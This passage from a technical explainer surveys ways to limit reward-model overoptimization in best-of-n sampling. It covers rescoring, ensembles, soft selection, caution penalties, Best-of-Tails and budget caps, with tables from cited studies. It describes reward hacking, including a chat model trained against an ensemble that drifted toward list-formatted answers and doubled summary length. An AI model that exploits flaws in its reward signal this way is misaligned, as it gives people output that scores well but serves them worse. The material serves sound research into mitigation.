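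Subtracting a fixed multiple of each box's noise level doesn't solve the problem in general. If the multiple is small, very noisy boxes can still be chosen, and if it is large, good boxes with moderate noise are ruled out. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues instead pick a fraction at random, keep that fraction of the boxes with the least noise, and choose the highest number among them. In the example with 1,000 boxes, this gives about 6.5. The rule needs only the order of the noise levels, but its general guarantee is weak. If half of the boxes are accurate enough, the guarantee is only 1/80 of the expected best reward.

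A standard reward model gives each response a single score but no estimate of that score's noise, so a developer using any of these rules has to estimate the noise some other way.

### Scoring the winner again

Another way to get an unbiased estimate of the winner's value is to choose the winner with one reward model and report its score from another. Suppose the second model's errors average zero for each response and are independent of the first model's errors. The choice then doesn't depend on the second model's errors, so the reported score is right on average. Double Q-learning uses the same idea. In the normal example, the winner's score averages 2.18 under the first model and 1.09 under the second, which matches its average true value. The regret is still 0.45 because the same response wins.

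The developer could instead use the second model to improve the choice. Averaging the two scores halves the error variance and raises the winner's expected true reward from 1.09 to 1.26. The winner's expected averaged score is then 1.88, which again overestimates its true reward, by 0.63. If the reliability of the averaged scores is known, multiplying them by it (2/3 here) removes this overestimation without changing which output is chosen.

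Independent errors are hard to achieve. If the two models' errors have correlation q, a fraction q of the original shortfall remains after rescoring. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how much error two reward models can share. At each of three model sizes, they pretrained five T5 models that differed only in their random seeds, then turned each into five reward models by training it with different seeds on the same human comparisons. On ordinary test pairs of Reddit summaries, the 25 reward models of the largest size had almost the same accuracy, averaging 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

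Three kinds of judge scored the best of n summaries: the model that had chosen it, models with the same pretraining, and models with different pretraining. These are the average scores for the largest models.

| Budget n | Model that chose | Same pretraining | Different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 2.16 | 2.00 | 1.81 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

The overestimation measured at n = 64 was 0.25 points using models with the same pretraining and 0.53 using models with different pretraining. Both figures are probably too low, because every model was trained on the same comparisons and would share any errors that resulted from them.

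When reward models with different pretraining rescored the summaries, the winner kept 76% of its lead over an unselected one. This share was almost the same for every n from 2 to 64, as the normal model predicts, so a single multiplier would work well over this range. But 76% measures agreement between the reward models, and the share that is true reward could be lower.

### Reward-model ensembles

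An ensemble uses several reward models to make the choice. The average of K models has an error variance of

σ² · (q + (1 − q)/K),

where σ² is the error variance of one model and q is the correlation between two models' errors on the same response. In the normal example, five models raise the expected true reward of the best of ten from 1.09 to 1.40 if their errors are independent, but only to 1.22 at q = 0.5 and 1.11 at q = 0.9. At q = 0.5, even an unlimited number of models would reach only 1.26.

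*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares averaging an ensemble's scores with two more cautious rules. One uses the lowest score, and the other subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. Suppose five models each give one response a 2, while four give another response a 1 and the fifth gives it a 7. The second response has the higher average, 2.2, but its lowest score is 1, and subtracting half its variance of 5.76 leaves −0.68. Both cautious rules choose the first response, which scores 2 under each.

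Each ensemble had five reward models with 44 million parameters each, trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the labels and the true rewards. When choosing among up to 12,500 outputs, all three rules ended with gold scores up to about 30% higher than the average for single models. When a random 25% of the labels were wrong, the improvement was up to about 75%. Gold scores did not decline under the two cautious rules in either case, but they did under the plain average when labels were wrong. All five models learned from the same wrong labels, so they may have shared some of the resulting errors.

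Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons and found smaller benefits. At n = 64, the summary chosen by a single reward model beat an unselected summary on 85.3% of prompts, as judged by a larger reward model. Averaging the scores of five models with the same pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with different pretraining raised it to 90.0%. Taking the lowest score from the latter five gave 88.3%, so this more cautious rule did not improve on averaging here.

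The cautious rules are also sensitive to each reward model's zero point on a prompt, which is arbitrary. Shifting one model's zero point can change which response has the highest minimum score, though not which has the highest average. Eisenstein and colleagues reduced this problem by adding a training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

Ensembles do not remove errors that every member makes. When the same researchers trained a chat model against an ensemble, about half of its answers became lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the human comparisons. In another run, summaries doubled in length. Later projects have tried to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes models that share everything except their output layers, and others that average the weights of several reward models into one. Members with more in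 common are likely to share more errors.

### Softer selection

Soft best-of-n draws n candidates and chooses one with probability proportional to exp(β · score). *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) derives this rule by maximising the expected score plus 1/β times the entropy of the choice, a measure of its randomness. If β is zero, every candidate is equally likely to be chosen. As β grows, the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n.

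They replace each score by its quantile, so all scores lie between 0 and 1, and prove that the divergence from the reference policy is at most

log[n / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−β))].

This limit stays below β however large n is, while the divergence of best-of-n can keep growing. They also measure the reward model's error by (1/β) · log E[exp(β(R − S)²)], where both rewards are quantiles and the expectation is over the reference policy's responses. At β = 0 this is the mean squared error. As β grows and selection gets stronger, rare, large errors count for more, and the measure approaches the largest squared error of any response.

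With a very large pool, soft best-of-n becomes the exponential tilt. With the right β, it can therefore reach an expected true reward of 0.67 in Wahi's five-answer example with model A, compared with 0.29 for best-of-100. But if the calibration curve never falls, the top-scoring candidate is the best choice on average, so adding randomness to the selection cannot raise the expected true reward.

Khalaf and colleagues tested this rule on 60,000 responses to one prompt. They made the proxy equal to true reward except in the top 5% of scores, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. When choosing among about 50 or more responses, soft best-of-n with the best β gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. They had to know the true rewards to find that β.

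### Penalising unusual responses

Yu and colleagues lower the scores of responses unlike those the reference policy usually generates. They train a small network on ordinary responses to predict the reward model's internal features. The network should predict poorly on an unusual response, so they subtract a multiple of its squared prediction error from the reward-model score. They call this penalty "caution". Training the network requires prompts and sampled responses but no ratings.

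They trained it only on GSM8K and tested it on three sets of problems. The table gives the accuracy of the selected answers in per cent. The first column shows the peak over all budgets, and the others show the accuracy at n = 512.

| Problems | Reward model, best budget | Reward model | Reward model and penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
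| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The penalty prevented much of the decline. But on MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, the combined score at n = 512 did worse than the reward model alone at its best budget. On both sets, ignoring the reward model's score and choosing the most predictable response would have worked better.

Accuracy also depends on the weight given to the penalty. In a separate comparison on GSM8K at n = 512, it rose from 72.5% with a weight of 0.2 to 81.0% with a weight of 0.8. A developer would need some known correct answers to choose the weight. The method also assumes that overrated responses are unusual, so it would probably not help with Wahi's model B, which overrates the policy's most common answer.

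### Using the shape of the scores

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, adjust the selection rule for each prompt. They scale the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and estimate how tightly the highest ones crowd towards 1. If r_i is the i-th highest score, the estimate from the top K scores is

κ = average over i = 1, …, K of log[(1 − r_(K+1)) / (1 − r_i)].

For example, with K = 2, κ is 1.39 when the top scores are 0.99, 0.96 and 0.92, and 0.12 when the top scores are 0.70, 0.68 and 0.65. They call a large κ a heavy tail, but here the term means many scores close to the maximum, not extreme errors.

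The method then sets α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is a constant, and chooses a candidate with score r with probability proportional to

[1 + (α − 1)r/λ]^(1/(α − 1)).

The constant λ sets how much more weight the rule gives to high scores. The rule is almost the same as soft best-of-n when α is near 1, but at α = 2 the weight rises only linearly with the score, as in InferenceTimePessimism. The method therefore becomes more cautious when many scores are close to the maximum. With κ₀ = 0.1, the two sets of scores above give α = 1.93 and 1.55.

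Hsu and colleagues tested budgets of up to 1,024 samples on mathematics and multiple-choice science questions, with three language models and four reward models. They report that the method reached a higher peak accuracy than InferenceTimePessimism and that its accuracy did not decline as that of best-of-n did. Estimating κ requires no labels, but the estimate can be noisy when n is below 50, and the constants need validation.

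The estimate also depends on the scale of the scores. Replacing 1 − r with its square root for every response halves κ without changing the ranking, so the same responses could be treated more or less cautiously depending on the scale.

### Choosing the budget

A developer can also keep ordinary best-of-n and limit the budget. HedgeTune, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, does this with a set of responses that have both proxy scores and true rewards. It converts the scores to quantiles and finds the n at which a small increase in the budget would no longer change the selected value. If g(u) is the average true reward at quantile u, this n satisfies

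∫ g(u) · (1 + n log u) · u^(n−1) du = 0,

with the integral running from 0 to 1. The factor 1 + n log u is negative below u = e^(−1/n) and positive above it, so the equation balances the responses that become less likely against those that become more likely. The same approach can set β in soft best-of-n.

The algorithm assumes that the selected value has at most one turning point, but in the earlier counterexample it peaks near n = 2 and has a local minimum near n = 10. The equation has a solution near each of these points. Estimating V_n at every budget avoids this mistaken assumption and needs no additional data.

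*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* proposes a stopping rule that needs no labels. As the scores come in, the system fits two normal distributions to them and assumes the one with the higher mean represents the correct answers. If the distribution for incorrect answers has the larger spread, the system estimates the crossover budget n* from the earlier formula and stops once it has drawn that many candidates. It draws at least 32 candidates unless the planned budget is smaller.

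With the RAMO reward model, this rule raised accuracy and saved computation on problems with reward hacking, but it did not raise accuracy on the others. Even with perfect estimates, it can stop far too late, because the crossover comes after accuracy peaks. In the earlier example, accuracy peaks at 15 candidates and the crossover comes at about 260. The rule also depends on correct answers scoring higher on average than incorrect ones. Yano and colleagues think exceptions are rare with well-trained reward models, but Starling-7B usually ranked incorrect Python programs above correct ones.

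Gui and colleagues choose the budget from labelled outcomes. They divide a task's prompts into two halves and use one half to check whether the four highest-scoring responses of 32 are less accurate than average. If so, they cap the budget at the value that worked best on that half and measure the result on the other half, then swap the halves and repeat. Measuring on separate prompts avoids another winner's curse, since the cap is chosen for having the highest of several noisy estimates.

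Compared with always using n = 32, the caps raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 percentage points over the 65 pairs of task and reward model (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 1.68). Essentially all of this came from the six pairs at risk, where the gain was 9.2 points. For reward models such as Starling-7B, where accuracy was highest at n = 1, the ideal cap is n = 1, which means not using the reward model at all. A rank-based version of soft best-of-n did almost as well, gaining 0.68 points overall and 9.2 on the six pairs.

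The average true reward of the responses selected on the held-out half of the labelled prompts also gives an unbiased estimate of V_n, the value of the system as a whole, whatever the proxy scores were. It does not give an unbiased estimate of the true reward of any individual response.

### What each method assumes

The last column of the table lists the labelled data a developer needs after training the first reward model.

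| Method | Account of the error | Labelled data |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shrinkage | Calibration, with a straight curve | Ratings of several responses per prompt |
| Rescoring by another model | Selection on noise, with independent errors | Comparisons to train the second model |
| Ensemble | Selection on noise, with errors that differ between models | None for the average; gold scores or ratings to set a variance penalty |
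| Soft best-of-n | Any, if the calibration curve falls near the top | True rewards to set β |
| Caution | Systematic error on unusual responses | None for the predictor; correct answers to set the penalty |
| Best-of-Tails | Tails, judged from the scores alone | None for κ; validation data for the constants |
| Early stopping | Tails, with noisier scores for wrong answers | None |
| HedgeTune | Any, if V_n has a single peak | True rewards paired with proxy scores |
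| Held-out cap | Any | Correctness labels on two sets of prompts |

Best-of-Tails and the early-stopping rule adapt to each prompt using only its scores, so they treat two prompts with identical scores the same way, even when the top-scoring answers are right for one and wrong for the other. This may explain why the spread of the highest scores was such a poor predictor in the tests by Gui and colleagues.
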